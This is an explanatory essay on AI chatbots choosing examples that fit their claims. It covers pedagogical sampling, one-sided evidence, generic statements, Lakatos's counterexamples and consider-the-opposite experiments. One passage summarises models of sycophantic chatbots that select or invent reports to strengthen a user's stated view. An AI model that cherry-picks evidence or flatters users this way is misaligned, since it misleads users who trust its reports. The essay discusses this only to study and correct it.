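# Supplying counterexamples alongside the supporting examples an AI chooses

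## What readers assume about examples an AI has chosen

AI chatbots often give examples when they answer a general question. Someone who asks whether a four-day working week hurts output may read that it usually does not, followed by a few firms that tried it and did well. These firms are *supporting examples*, cases the AI chose because they fit the claim, but readers tend to take them as typical. One proposed remedy is to add *counterexamples* automatically. These are cases that the claim covers but that do not fit it, such as a firm that shortened its week and saw output fall.

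Researchers who study AI answers treat one-sided evidence as a hazard. *SafeTutors* (2026), a benchmark for AI tutoring systems, lists presenting a contested topic through selective evidence as a fault, along with excessive trust in the AI's authority. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a more encouraging result, that participants did not rely more on wrong AI advice when the AI pointed to pieces of evidence as its explanation than when it gave none. But it also warns that cherry-picked evidence could be highly persuasive, and may get harder to spot as the underlying documents get longer.

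### Three firms out of forty

Suppose 40 firms tried a four-day week. An AI claims that the shorter week does not hurt output and accurately describes three firms whose output held up. It could give the same answer whether output had held up at 4, 28 or 38 of the 40 firms.

The evidence the three firms provide depends on the *selection rule*, the procedure that picked them from all the available cases. *Random sampling* draws cases without regard to whether they fit the claim. Some psychology papers call this weak sampling. *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning* (Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths, 2014) describes it as picking any object from the whole set and only then labelling it as fitting or not. Three successes in three random draws would be informative about the forty firms, because the chance of getting them is about 1 in 2,500 if 4 firms succeeded, 33% if 28 did and 85% if 38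 did.

Now take a reader who starts with all success rates equally likely and treats the three firms as random draws. The standard formula for her situation, Laplace's rule of succession, adds one to the number of successes and two to the number of draws:

$$\frac{3+1}{3+2} = 80\%$$

That is the success rate she should expect among the firms she has not seen. The answer on her screen is the same whichever of the three totals is true, so she arrives at 80% in every case. The real rate among the forty is 10%, 70% or 95%, so her estimate is far too high in the first case, somewhat too high in the second and too low in the third.

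Suppose instead that the AI looked through the forty firms and picked three that had done well to support a claim. It can do this whenever at least three firms succeeded, so the chance of seeing three good firms is 100% whether the total is 4, 28 or 38. A reader who knew how the AI chose would therefore learn only that at least three firms succeeded. She should still expect a 50% success rate among the other 37, the same rate she expected before seeing the examples. The difference between 50% and 80% comes entirely from what she assumes about how the AI picked them.

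Readers can also assume, more generously, that the AI chose its cases so that they would infer the truth from them, as a good teacher would. This is called *helpful sampling*. A helpful AI that knew of only 4 successes in 40 would not show just three of the successes.

### Taking the AI for a teacher

Most models of learning, as Shafto and colleagues point out, assume that examples arrive by some fairly uninformative random process. Teaching does not work like that, since the teacher knows the answer and picks cases for their effect on the learner. Their model has one line for each party:

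$$P_\text{teacher}(d \mid h) \propto P_\text{learner}(h \mid d)^{\alpha}$$

$$P_\text{learner}(h \mid d) \propto P_\text{teacher}(d \mid h)\,P(h)$$

Here *h* is a hypothesis, such as a particular success rate, *d* is the set of examples, and *P(h)* is what the learner believed beforehand. In the upper line, the teacher favours examples that would leave the learner believing the right hypothesis, and α sets how strongly. When α is zero, the teacher picks at random among examples consistent with the truth; the researchers kept it at 1. The lower line is ordinary Bayesian updating by a learner who knows how the teacher chooses examples. Each line depends on the other's result, so one way to solve them is to start from random sampling and alternate between the two until the values stop changing.

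Shafto and colleagues tested this on 73 undergraduates with a game about a rectangle on a board. Some students played teacher, marking points inside or outside the rectangle to help someone else work out where it was. They concentrated their inside points in the corners (87% against 13% elsewhere, per unit of area) and their outside points just beyond the edge (97%). Students in the learner's role who believed that a teacher had chosen the points drew rectangles with two inside points near the corners, as the model predicts. Students who had picked the points themselves did not show this tendency. The experimenters had actually generated the supposed teacher's points from a set of patterns, so believing that a teacher had chosen them was enough to change the inference.

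The same arithmetic applies to the forty firms. Suppose the reader thinks totals of 4, 28 and 38 successes are equally likely, and the AI decides how many successes to include among the three firms it shows. If it shows three successes and she treats them as random draws, 38 becomes about 2.6 times as likely as 28. One round of teacher-and-learner reasoning, with α at 1, raises that ratio to about 3.9, because a helpful AI that knew of 28 successes would more probably have shown two successes and one failure. If the AI only ever shows successes, the correct ratio is 1, so trusting it to be helpful leaves her further from the correct ratio than assuming random draws.

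What a teacher leaves out also influences learners. Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011), in *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy*, gave 85 preschoolers at a science museum a toy that could squeak, light up, play notes and show a mirror image, none of it obvious from the outside. With some children, the experimenter said she would show how her toy worked, and made it squeak. With others, she did the same but then broke off, saying she had forgotten to write something down. A third group saw her set off the squeak as if by accident, and a fourth saw no demonstration. Each child then played alone. Children found an average of 0.72 of the three other functions after the complete lesson, compared with 1.3 after the interrupted lesson, 1.2 after the accident and 1.15 with no demonstration.

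The interrupted lesson matters most here because its wording was the same up to the break, but a child could no longer assume the teacher had finished. Bonawitz and colleagues interpret the result as a sensible inference. A knowledgeable teacher who had more to show would have shown it, so her silence is evidence that there is nothing more. An AI answer that presents three successful firms and then ends neatly similarly invites readers to conclude that there are no failures to show.

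The experiments with preschoolers and rectangles don't show whether readers treat a chatbot as a teacher. They might, because Bonawitz and colleagues define a teacher as any knowledgeable, helpful partner who instructs someone less knowledgeable, and a chatbot can seem to fit that definition when it fluently answers the question a person asked. A reader who distrusts chatbots may not make the inference.

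A user can still be misled if she doesn't think of the AI as a teacher but merely assumes that it reports fairly. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) models a user who reasons perfectly but believes that the bot picks a fact at random and reports it truthfully. The bot actually gives whatever report most strengthens the opinion she has just voiced, whether or not the report is true. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) model an AI that states no falsehoods but selects cases that fit the user's stated hypothesis. The user treats these cases as if they were sampled from the world, so she becomes more confident without getting closer to the truth, a prediction they also tested with a number-rule game. In both models, the user can be misled without being biased or careless, because her one mistake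 is about how the AI selects what to tell her.

### Knowing about selection and failing to correct for it

The obvious fix would be to tell the reader how the AI chose its examples. People can use such information, as Hayes, Banner and colleagues (2019) found in *Selective sampling and inductive inference*. In their first experiment, 100 undergraduates played scientists on an unexplored island, and all of them saw 20 small birds that turned out to have "plaxium blood". Half the students learned that the expedition had only had the time and resources to sample small birds. The rest learned that it had sampled only animals that passed a screening test for plaxium blood. Students in the screening group were less willing to believe that other animals had plaxium blood. This was reasonable, because the screening would have let through an ostrich or a mouse with plaxium blood, and none turned up.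 The small-birds group could infer nothing from the absence of mice, since the expedition hadn't sampled any. In three more experiments, people again drew narrower or wider conclusions from identical evidence depending on how it was collected.

Other experiments are less encouraging. In *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996) asked students to read short legal disputes and guess how many of 20 jurors had sided with the plaintiff. The jurors had read both sides' arguments. Many of the students read only one side's, and although the instructions repeatedly told them so, their guesses still leaned towards that side. Students who saw only the plaintiff's arguments guessed an average of 12.3 votes for the plaintiff, those who saw both sides' guessed 11.3, and those who saw only the defendant's guessed 9.5. When actors delivered longer arguments on videotape,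 the one-sided averages were further apart, at 12.6 and 7.7.

The missing arguments were not hard to guess, since both sides' cases used only facts from the background summary that everybody had. Yet students who had read only one side were also slightly more confident. The range within which they were 90% confident spanned 10.4 votes, compared with 11.1 for those who had read both sides. One-sided material is more coherent, and Brenner and colleagues suggest that this coherence makes people more confident.

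In their last experiment, half the students had to rate, before guessing, whether the side they had not read would be weaker or stronger than the one they had read. This cut the gap between plaintiff-only and defendant-only guesses from 7.1 votes to 2.7. On average, the students expected the missing side to be only slightly weaker. The gap therefore seems to come mostly from not thinking about the other side, rather than from thinking poorly of it.

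Legal arguments are not examples, though, and a prediction about jurors mixes the merits of a case with guesses about other people. Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, used numbers instead. A computer drew six numbers from the set 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants earned money for estimating their average. Each participant saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. An information source on the screen then showed the remaining numbers that agreed with the guess. If there were fewer than three, it added numbers from the other side to bring the total to three. Participants had to correctly answer questions about how this worked before they could begin.

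In one round, participants who had guessed "above" saw four numbers: 150, 110, 150 and 110. The two missing numbers had to be below 100, so the best guess for each was 70, and the best estimate of the average was (520 + 140)/6, or 110. Averaging only the four visible numbers gives 130. The median answer was 120. In a control group that saw a 70 in place of each missing number, the median was 110.

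In Enke's breakdown by person, about 60% of participants across three versions of the task were best described by one of two extremes, either correcting fully or averaging what they saw as if nothing were missing. The median of 120 therefore does not mean that everybody corrects halfway. Feedback on earlier rounds did not reduce the error. Harder sums increased it, even where the missing numbers were just as easy to infer. An on-screen reminder about the unseen numbers cut it by roughly half. Enke concludes that for many people the missing numbers never come to mind.

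Hayes's students took account of the selection rule, but many of Enke's participants did not, even though they had passed a test on it. This may be because the rule was the main thing to think about in the island study, whereas Enke's participants also had arithmetic to do. A person reading a chatbot's answer has plenty else to think about too, and usually nobody has told her the selection rule.

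### Showing the cases that do not fit

A notice under the answer saying that the AI selected its examples would probably do little by itself. Brenner's students had repeatedly received such notices. A question and a reminder did work, and both directed people's attention to the missing material as they were making their judgments.

The proposal is to include some of that material in the answer by showing cases that do not fit the claim next to those that do. It draws on *consider the opposite*, a debiasing method in which people think of ways their present judgment could be wrong, except that here the AI thinks of the cases for the reader. Hayes and colleagues offer a small hint that people take such cases into account. When they added five animals without plaxium blood to the 20 birds for some students, the difference between the two sampling stories shrank. Their model had predicted this,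 mainly because the extra animals should make the students who had been generalising most freely generalise less.

In the four-day week example, the AI would describe the three successful firms and then, without being asked, at least one of the forty whose output fell.

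## What a counterexample can and cannot show

The firm whose output fell is a counterexample because the claim covers it and does not hold for it. Other objections can look similar but fail one of these two conditions.

An economist might object that the three successful firms measured their own output and had reason to exaggerate it. This is a *counterargument*, a reason to doubt the claim, and it need not involve any particular case. If the AI adds that most of the evidence comes from office work, it gives a *caveat*. The reader learns that the claim may not extend to factories but doesn't see one where it failed. Someone who thinks output held up only because the firms bought new software that month accepts the three successes but offers an *alternative explanation* for them. A firm that kept its five-day week and saw output fall is a *contrast case*. It may be worth showing, but it can't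 conflict with a claim about firms that shortened their week.

A case can also undermine the reasoning behind a claim without refuting the claim itself. In *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, the philosopher Imre Lakatos (1963) calls a case that refutes a step in a mathematical proof a local counterexample, and one that refutes the conclusion a global counterexample. Suppose the AI says that output holds up because rested staff work faster. A firm whose staff worked no faster, but whose output held up because it hired more people, is a local counterexample. It casts doubt on the explanation but not on the claim that output holds up.

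### Universal, statistical and causal claims

How much one counterexample weakens a claim depends on the claim's wording. If the AI says that every firm that shortens its working week keeps up its output, one firm whose output drops refutes the claim. A pupil in Lakatos's dialogue points out that a single counterexample refutes a claim as effectively as ten.

"Most firms keep up their output" is a statistical claim, and a single exception barely weakens it. The philosopher Stephen Maitzen (2016) contrasts "All swans are white", which a single black swan refutes, with "Swans tend to be white", which means that swans are white substantially more often than not. People expect claims about tendencies to have exceptions.

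A counterexample can have only a small effect, as in the example of the forty firms. Suppose the reader knows that the AI picked three successful firms to suit its claim. If she started by treating every possible number of successes as equally likely, she now has 38 totals left, from 3 to 40. The claim that most firms succeeded is true for the 20 totals from 21 upwards, so she gives it a 53% chance. The AI then shows her one failing firm, which it also searched for. This rules out only a total of 40, so the claim is true for 19 of the remaining 37 totals, and its chance falls to 51%.

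A reader who treats all four firms as random draws reacts much more strongly. By Laplace's rule, the success rate she expects among the other firms drops from 80% to

$$\frac{3+1}{4+2} = 67\%$$

Whether this brings her closer to the truth depends on how many of the forty firms failed, and she can't learn that number from one failing firm.

Causal claims are harder to test against a single case. Suppose the AI says that a shorter week raises output, and a firm's output fell by 5% after it made the change. This isn't yet a counterexample. If the firm's biggest customer went bankrupt in the same month, output might have fallen by 15% with a five-day week. The firm's output alone doesn't show what difference the shorter week made. Similarly, a lifelong smoker who dies at 95 does not refute the claim that smoking causes lung cancer, because smoking raises the risk of the disease and many smokers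 never get it.

A single case can still show where a causal claim stops holding. Suppose a call centre closes on Fridays and answers fewer calls because nobody is there. Because the cause is clear, readers can work out which other workplaces would have the same problem. This is especially useful when the AI gives advice. If it recommends a four-day week, someone who runs a similar business should give the call centre a lot of weight, even if the other 39 firms did well.

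### Why generics survive exceptions

The AI's original claim, that a four-day week does not hurt output, contains neither "all" nor "most". Linguists call such sentences *generics*. "Ravens are black" is a standard example, and it remains true even though a few albino ravens are white. *Linguistic stereotyping in natural language*, a review of how people generalise about groups, notes that one boy who doesn't play with trucks disproves "All boys play with trucks" but not "Boys play with trucks". The review suggests that "all boys" keeps attention on the individual boys, whereas "boys" refers to the category as a single thing.

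No fixed share of exceptions makes a generic false. *Generic Generalizations*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives several examples. People accept "ducks lay eggs" although only mature females do, yet they reject "ducks are female", which is true of every duck that lays eggs. They accept "ticks carry Lyme disease" when about 1% of ticks carry it, and reject "humans are right-handed" when over 90% of humans are. Researchers still disagree about how people decide that a generic is justified (Hermans, Schaeken and colleagues, 2026, *When Do Generics Feel Justifiable?*). Someone who points to a failing firm therefore can't say how many more failures would make the AI's sentence false.

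Language models seem to handle exceptions much as people do. *Are LLMs classical or nonmonotonic reasoners?* (2024) tested seven language models on generics, such as "birds fly", along with exceptions, and the models' behaviour mirrored the human pattern, which is nonmonotonic. A classical reasoner who learns that penguins don't fly drops the belief that birds fly, while a nonmonotonic reasoner keeps it as a default and still assumes that Tweety the bird can fly unless Tweety turns out to be a penguin. An AI that adds a counterexample to its answer may therefore go on asserting the generic, and doing so would not be a contradiction.

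Readers can take a generic statement to cover more cases than it does. Cimpian, Brandone and Gelman (2010), in *Generic statements require little evidence for acceptance but have powerful implications*, gave people sentences about invented animals, such as "Lorches have purple feathers". Participants took this to mean that nearly all lorches had purple feathers, but they also judged such sentences true across a wide range of proportions, even when only 10% or 30% of lorches did. They were also more willing to accept generics about dangerous or distinctive properties.

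People can therefore accept a sentence on little evidence, while those who hear it come away with a much stronger belief. In an example from Brandone, Gelman and Hedglen (2015), someone who hears that parrots carry the disease psittacosis would reasonably assume that at least a majority of parrots have it. If people treated firms like lorches, they might accept "firms on a four-day week keep up their output" when only 4 of 40 firms had done so, and someone who then heard the sentence would assume that nearly all 40 had. The gap could be smaller for firms, though. Cella, Marchak and colleagues (2022), in *Generic Language For Social And Animal Kinds*, point out that the finding came from invented animals and that little was known about how far it extends.

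This can happen even if the AI never states the generic. In *Genericity and Inductive Inference*, Schiller argues that seeing cases that fit a generalisation supports belief in the generic, rather than in the corresponding claim about "all". He considers this reasoning instinct typically, but not always, correct. On his account, a reader who sees three firms succeed with four-day weeks may sensibly conclude that four-day weeks work. If she then tells someone that "four-day weeks work", that person may take her to mean that they nearly always work.

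One failing firm disproves only the claim that all firms succeed, since 39 successes out of 40 would still be nearly all. It is still useful because it gives readers a reason not to apply the generalisation to certain cases. Someone who has heard only that birds fly will assume that a penguin does, and a call centre manager who has heard only about the three successful firms will assume that her own output would hold up. Reading about the call centre that closed on Fridays gives her a reason to check. The most useful counterexample is therefore one whose relevant features readers can recognise in their own situation.

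More careful wording can also help. In *Generics in science communication*, a 2026 study of how laypeople, scientists and language models interpret research conclusions, participants thought generics applied more widely than past-tense conclusions. Overall, they also rated the past-tense conclusions as more credible. Saying "output held up at three firms" instead of "four-day weeks don't hurt output" may therefore lead to less overgeneralising without reducing trust in the AI, but it would not tell the manager about the phones.

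### How a claimant can respond

The dialogue in Lakatos is about a formula for polyhedra, solids with flat faces. If *V*, *E* and *F* are the numbers of corners, edges and faces, then

$$V - E + F = 2$$

A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. The teacher offers a proof that corners minus edges plus faces equals 2 for every polyhedron. The first step is to imagine the solid as hollow rubber, cut out one face and stretch the rest flat on the blackboard. A pupil then produces a cube with a smaller, cube-shaped hollow inside it. This has 16 corners, 24 edges and 12 faces, so the formula gives 4, and the solid cannot be stretched flat after a face is removed.

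One pupil, Gamma, wants to scrap the formula. Another, Delta, rejects the counterexample instead. He says the nested cubes are a monster, not a polyhedron, and changes the definition to exclude them. When the others find solids that satisfy his new definition and still break the formula, he changes it again. Lakatos calls this monster-barring. A third pupil, Alpha, mockingly suggests defining a polyhedron as anything that obeys the formula, which would settle the matter and leave nothing to investigate. An AI could treat a failing firm in the same way, by saying that the firm never adopted a *real* four-day week because its staff answered emails on Fridays.

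The essay continues in *Proofs and Refutations (II)*, where Rho rejects counterexamples more subtly, by redescribing them until they fit the formula. The others count 12 star-shaped faces on a spiky solid called the urchin, so the formula gives −6. Rho insists that they are misreading 60 ordinary triangles as stars, and with his count of corners and edges the formula gives 2. Alpha points out that both descriptions are possible, but Rho accepts only the one that fits.

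Beta narrows the claim by listing the solids for which the formula fails as exceptions. He excludes solids with cavities after seeing the nested cubes, and solids with tunnels after seeing a picture frame. The teacher asks how he can know that his list is complete. Beta then retreats to convex solids, which have no dents or holes. The teacher objects that there might be exceptions even among these, and that Beta may have given up many other solids for which the formula holds.

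The teacher's own method is to find the step of the proof that failed and make it a condition of the claim. The nested cubes and the picture frame both fail at the stretching step, so he restricts the formula to solids that can lie flat once they have lost a face. Alpha refutes this with a small cube sitting on a larger one, which stretches flat but gives 3 in the formula. The proof relies on a diagonal cut always splitting a face in two, but a single cut across the ring-shaped face around the base of the small cube doesn't split it. The teacher therefore adds the condition that every such cut must split the face. His method doesn't rule out more exceptions, but each one teaches him something about why the formula works.

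Given the call centre counterexample, an AI that lists exceptions would say that a four-day week does not hurt output, except at call centres. One that retreats to the cases it is sure of would limit the claim to software firms. One that revises its reasoning would notice that it had assumed staff could make up for the lost day by working faster, which they can't do when customers decide when to ring. It would then say that output holds up where staff can make up the work on other days. From that version, a reader could also see that a four-day week might hurt output at a bus company, even though the examples did not include one.

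Lakatos's pupils have to respond to a counterexample because their claim is about all polyhedra. But an AI that makes a generic claim about firms can say it never meant every firm and leave its sentence unchanged.

### Borderline, disputed and rare cases

Suppose a firm fits forty hours into four ten-hour days, and its output falls. Whether this is a counterexample depends on whether a "four-day week" means fewer days or fewer hours. When Lakatos's pupils argue about the nested cubes, the teacher says they must agree on their terms before a counterexample can count as objective criticism. He then asks for a case that even the most restrictive definition would allow. An AI could look for a failing firm that cut both days and hours. If it can find only the borderline firm, it should say which meaning makes that firm a counterexample. It must also apply the same meaning to the supporting examples,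 so if it excludes this firm because of its ten-hour days, it must exclude successful firms that had them too.

When the facts of a counterexample are disputed, the AI should say so, because a reader who later learns of the dispute may wonder what else the AI misdescribed. Suppose the claim is that every firm keeps up its output, and a newspaper reports that output fell at one firm, which the firm denies. The firm is a counterexample if the report is accurate, but may be a supporting example if it isn't. A reader who thinks the report is 60% likely to be right should give the claim at most a 40% chance of being true. If the claim were only that most firms keep up their output, the disputed report would give her even less reason to change her mind than a confirmed fall would.

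A rare exception can deserve space in medical advice. Penicillin is safe for most people, and one patient's dangerous allergy to it hardly affects that statistical claim, but to another patient with the same allergy, the exception matters more than the rule. Medical journals often use generics. *Hasty generalizations and generics in medical research*, a systematic review, found them in 76.6% of the articles it examined from *The Lancet* but only 11.8% of those from *JAMA*. An AI that repeats a generic conclusion may leave a patient thinking that it applies to nearly everyone.

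How the AI words the exception matters too. "Penicillin causes dangerous allergic reactions" is also a generic, and one about a danger, so people may accept it readily and overestimate how often the reactions happen. It would be safer to say that a small minority of patients are allergic, and that anyone who has reacted to penicillin before should tell the doctor.

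## Considering the opposite and what the experiments found

A well-worded counterexample helps only if the reader takes it into account. Most of the evidence that readers might do so comes from psychology experiments on considering the opposite. In most of those experiments, people had to think of the contrary material themselves. Counterexamples that people think of themselves are called *generated counterexamples*, and those that someone else gives them are called *supplied counterexamples*. An AI that adds a failing firm to its answer supplies a counterexample, so the older results may not apply.

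The idea is about four centuries old. Levine, in *Francis Bacon on confirmation bias*, quotes Bacon's complaint that affirmatives move and excite people more than negatives do. Bacon adds that in establishing a true axiom, "the negative instance is the more forcible of the two". Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, credit him with first noticing that people fail to consider possibilities that conflict with their current beliefs. They thought this failure caused several biases, and tested whether making people consider the opposite would reduce two of them.

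### Being fair and considering the opposite

The first bias was in how people read new evidence. In 1979, Charles Lord and two colleagues gave 48 Stanford students, some in favour of capital punishment and some against, short summaries of two studies. One study found that the death penalty deterred crime and the other that it didn't. *Improving Lawyers’ Judgment* (Frenkel and Stark, 2015) reports that each camp thought the study on its own side was better and came away more committed to its original view.

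The 1984 experiment repeated this exercise with three groups, each made up of 20 supporters and 20 opponents. The first group got no special instructions and became more polarised, as in 1979. The researchers told the second group to be as objective and unbiased as possible, but it became just as polarised as the first. Members of the third group had to ask themselves, at each step, whether they would have rated the study as highly or as poorly if the same study had produced the opposite result. Their beliefs polarised significantly less.

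For example, a summary from a later experiment with the same design compares ten pairs of neighbouring American states. In eight of the pairs, the state with the death penalty has the higher murder rate. A supporter of the death penalty might object that neighbouring states differ in too many other ways for a useful comparison. She can then ask herself whether she would have made the same objection if the state with the death penalty had the lower murder rate in eight of the pairs. If she wouldn't have, she is applying a double standard, and she can discover this without knowing whether the death penalty deters anyone.

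An instruction to be fair doesn't give her anything that specific to do. Frenkel and Stark note that people are generally unaware of such biases, and someone who believes she is already being fair will see no reason to read differently.

The second experiment looked at how people test an impression of someone's personality. Griffin describes the bias in *Intuitive Judgment and the Evaluation of Evidence*. People who want to find out whether somebody is an extravert ask about extraverted qualities and find that most people are extraverts, while those who check for introversion ask about introverted qualities and find that most people are introverts. Almost anyone asked what they like about parties can think of something, so the answer is weak evidence that they are an extravert. An AI that looks only for successful four-day weeks has the same problem. Lord and colleagues again found that getting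 people to consider the opposite corrected the bias more than telling them to be fair and unbiased.

Frenkel and Stark also cite a later study of criminal investigations as evidence that such instructions can reduce biased testing. Students read the first half of a police file about a home invasion and shooting, which pointed only weakly to one suspect. An investigator who settles on a suspect this early may look for evidence against him and neglect evidence that would clear him.

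Lord and colleagues got people to consider the opposite both through explicit instructions and through materials that made the opposite possibilities easier to notice. The materials are the closest early parallel to supplied counterexamples, because an AI controls what is on the page but has little control over how people think while they read it. In the personality task, a page might describe a typical introvert alongside the typical extravert. An interviewer who had read both might think to ask what the stranger likes about a quiet evening at home.

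The parallel isn't exact. A description of an introvert reminds the interviewer of a possibility but isn't evidence about the stranger, whereas a firm whose output fell is both a reminder and evidence, though a single firm may be very weak evidence. But a reader can find fault with a particular firm and then feel that she has dealt with the opposite, which is harder to do with a bare possibility.

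Later work also raises doubts about how often people harden their views when they read contrary evidence. *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (Guess and Coppock, 2020) describes three large survey experiments, on gun control, the minimum wage and capital punishment. The capital punishment experiment followed the 1979 procedure, but some participants read two reports on the same side and others read a mixed pair. Each report against deterrence lowered conservatives' belief in deterrence by about 0.44 points on a seven-point scale, and each report in favour raised liberals' belief by about 0.40. Both groups therefore moved towards evidence one might expect them to resist. Their support for the death penalty changed less.

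Guess and Coppock found no backlash in any partisan or ideological group. The only hint of it appeared on one measure, among people who thought gun control unimportant, and it disappeared after a correction for the number of comparisons. This is encouraging for supplied counterexamples because participants moved a little in the direction of the evidence they received, even though no one had told them to consider the opposite. It also suggests that a reader can change her belief about a fact, such as whether output fell, without changing her mind about the policy.

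### Why contrary knowledge comes to mind

An AI's reader usually has no prior commitment as strong as people's views on capital punishment, but may simply be too confident. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) asked participants to choose between two answers to general-knowledge questions and say how likely the one they chose was to be right. When participants first had to write down a reason why their answer might be wrong, their confidence matched their accuracy better. Writing down a reason why it was right made no such difference, presumably because they had already thought of reasons in its favour. Similarly, a fourth example of a successful firm may add little to an answer that already gives three.

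Considering the opposite also helps against *anchoring*, the tendency for people's estimates to shift towards a number they have just seen. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000), in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, tested this outside the laboratory on experts who priced a used car. The anchor had less effect on those who listed arguments against it.

Their explanation is that an expert who considers whether a car is worth a high price thinks of its good points, such as a sound engine. These are still on her mind when she gives her own estimate, so it comes out high. When she has to say why the price is wrong, she also thinks of its faults, such as rust. *Aiding Lay Decision Making Using a Cognitive Competencies Approach* describes a similar effect with imagined events. People who imagine an outcome later judge it more likely, because memories that fit it become easier to recall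 and memories linked to other outcomes become harder to recall.

In a second study, Mussweiler and colleagues found that the effects of the anchor and of considering the opposite were additive. Considering the opposite moves the estimate away from the anchor, but the anchor still affects it. If examples work in a similar way, a failing firm would offset some of the three successful firms' influence on the reader, but not all of it.

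This account implies that a counterexample's effect depends on what the reader already knows. The call centre that closed on Fridays may remind a hotel manager of guests who arrive that day and of the last time she was short of staff. A student who has never had a job has no such memories, so he has only the one example.

The contrary material need not be the exact opposite. Hirt and Markman (1995) asked people to explain either one or two hypothetical outcomes of an event, and then to judge how likely various outcomes were. Explaining two outcomes reduced bias even when neither was the opposite of the other. They argued that once people have considered one alternative, they go on to imagine more. But the alternative had to seem plausible, which matters when an AI chooses counterexamples. Reading about a firm that shortened its week during an earthquake is unlikely to make anybody think of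 other ways a four-day week could go wrong, but reading about a firm whose output held up for a year and then slipped might, even though it did well at first.

The review *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* describes two other explanations. People who face two conflicting possibilities may simply choose an answer halfway between them. Or thinking about alternatives may make them feel unsure, so they move their answers to the middle of the scale.

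The difference between these explanations matters when a claim is nearly always true. Suppose that output held up at 38 of the 40 firms. A reader who simply moves her estimate toward the middle will be further from the truth after reading about a failing firm, while a reader who recalls relevant knowledge may notice that the firm is unusual. If everyone in an experiment starts out overconfident, the counterexample would seem to help both readers, because any move toward the middle is an improvement. To tell them apart, researchers need to include claims that are nearly always true and check whether people wrongly abandon them.

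Outside the standard tasks, the benefits can be very small. For *Reasons Pro et Contra as a Debiasing Technique in Legal Contexts*, Zenker, Dahlman and colleagues (2018) sent a questionnaire to judges at Swedish municipal courts, and 239 professional judges and 372 lay judges replied. The questionnaire described a witness to an assault who had recently served two years in prison for weapons offences, and asked how far his conviction counted against his credibility. Before answering, some of the judges had to write down reasons why the conviction would affect his credibility and reasons why it wouldn't.

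Among the professional judges, 7 of the 143 who answered straight away thought the conviction was clearly or strongly to the witness's disadvantage, compared with none of the 96 who gave reasons. Zenker and colleagues put the probability that giving reasons had reduced the weight professional judges placed on the conviction at 87%, which they call weak evidence at best. For lay judges the probability was only 38%. Their answers were almost identical whether or not they gave reasons, with 63% of those who answered straight away and 61% of those who gave reasons thinking the conviction didn't matter.

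This is a harder test than most because few of the judges seemed biased to begin with, which left little to correct. The comparison is also imperfect because fewer professional judges returned the longer questionnaire and the researchers dropped anyone who had left the reasons blank, so the people who remained may have been more careful than average. Still, the exercise had little effect, and it is more like an AI answer that gives supporting examples and counterexamples together than a one-sided instruction is.

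### When contrary reasons are hard to find

Schwarz, Sanna and colleagues (2007), in *Metacognitive Experiences and the Intricacies of Setting People Straight*, argue that when people have to think of contrary reasons themselves, asking for more reasons can help less. People treat the difficulty of coming up with reasons as information, so someone who struggles to think of ways she could be wrong may conclude that there aren't many.

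Researchers first found the effect with examples. In a 1991 experiment, people who recalled a few occasions when they had been assertive rated themselves as more assertive than people who recalled many. The second group had more evidence but had found it hard to collect. When the researchers told people that unfamiliar background music might interfere with the task, the result reversed, and those who recalled more examples rated themselves as more assertive. They could blame the music for the difficulty, so they based their ratings on the examples they had recalled.

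Sanna and Schwarz tested the same idea on students before their first psychology exam. Some listed 3 thoughts about succeeding or failing, which they found easy, some listed 12, which they found hard, and others listed none. Four weeks before the exam, students who listed no thoughts were as optimistic as those who listed 3 about succeeding. Listing 3 thoughts about failing made students less confident, and so did listing 12 about succeeding, but listing 12 about failing did not.

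The students' study plans showed the same pattern. Four weeks before the exam, students who had listed no thoughts predicted that they would finish preparing 4.4 days ahead of it. Students who were asked five minutes before the exam reported finishing only 0.3 days ahead. Listing three thoughts about failure made the early predictions more realistic, but listing 12 did not.

In other experiments, considering the opposite backfired. Participants read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas, learned who had won, and then listed ways it could have ended differently. Listing a few ways reduced *hindsight bias*, the feeling of having known all along how things would turn out, but listing many increased it above its usual level. In another version, everyone listed five ways, but some participants had to furrow their brows, which gives a feeling of effort, and this alone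 increased the bias.

These results need some caution because Sanna was an author of the exam and war studies, and in 2012 other researchers publicly questioned the data behind some of his work. The idea is more credible where other teams have found support for it. Kadous, Krische and Sedor (2006), whose study Schwarz and colleagues also describe, asked professional market analysts to think of 2 or 12 ways a company's plan might fail. Thinking of two made the analysts' forecasts less optimistic, but thinking of 12 did not.

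The analysts who struggled to list 12 ways got no benefit from the exercise, but Schwarz and colleagues don't report that they became more optimistic than analysts who had listed none. So it is safer to say that considering the opposite stops working when it gets too hard than to say that it makes people's judgment worse. Even the studies by Sanna and Schwarz did not always find that the exercise backfired. After the 2000 presidential election, they asked people to recall the popular-vote lead they had predicted for Al Gore over George W. Bush. Just before the election, people had predicted a lead of about 5 percentage points. Afterwards, those who only recalled their prediction remembered a lead of 0.58 points, and those who first listed 12 ways Gore could have won remembered 0.61.

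Another group in that study listed 12 ways and then read that the task was extremely difficult and that perhaps only people who knew a lot about politics could complete it. This gave them a different explanation for their difficulty. They remembered predicting a lead of 7.52 points, when they had actually predicted 4.71. Once people gave less weight to how hard the contrary thoughts were to produce, the thoughts did have an effect, but it was large enough to create a bias in the other direction.

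The difficulty of thinking of counterexamples is sometimes a good guide to how common they are. An expert who has studied hundreds of four-day weeks and can't think of one that failed has good reason to believe failures are rare. Someone who has never read about four-day weeks will also struggle to think of one, but only because she knows so little. If an AI claimed that the policy works and then told her to list a dozen firms where it had failed, she might give up after one or two and end up believing the claim more firmly.

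### Reading reasons that someone else found

A supplied counterexample spares the reader this search. The most direct evidence that this matters comes from a 1996 study by Wänke, Bless and Biller. People who had listed many arguments were less persuaded by them than people who had listed few, but participants who only read the lists were more persuaded by the longer ones. Schwarz and colleagues use this result to rule out the explanation that long lists persuade their writers less because the later items are worse, since worse items should also make a long list less persuasive to readers.

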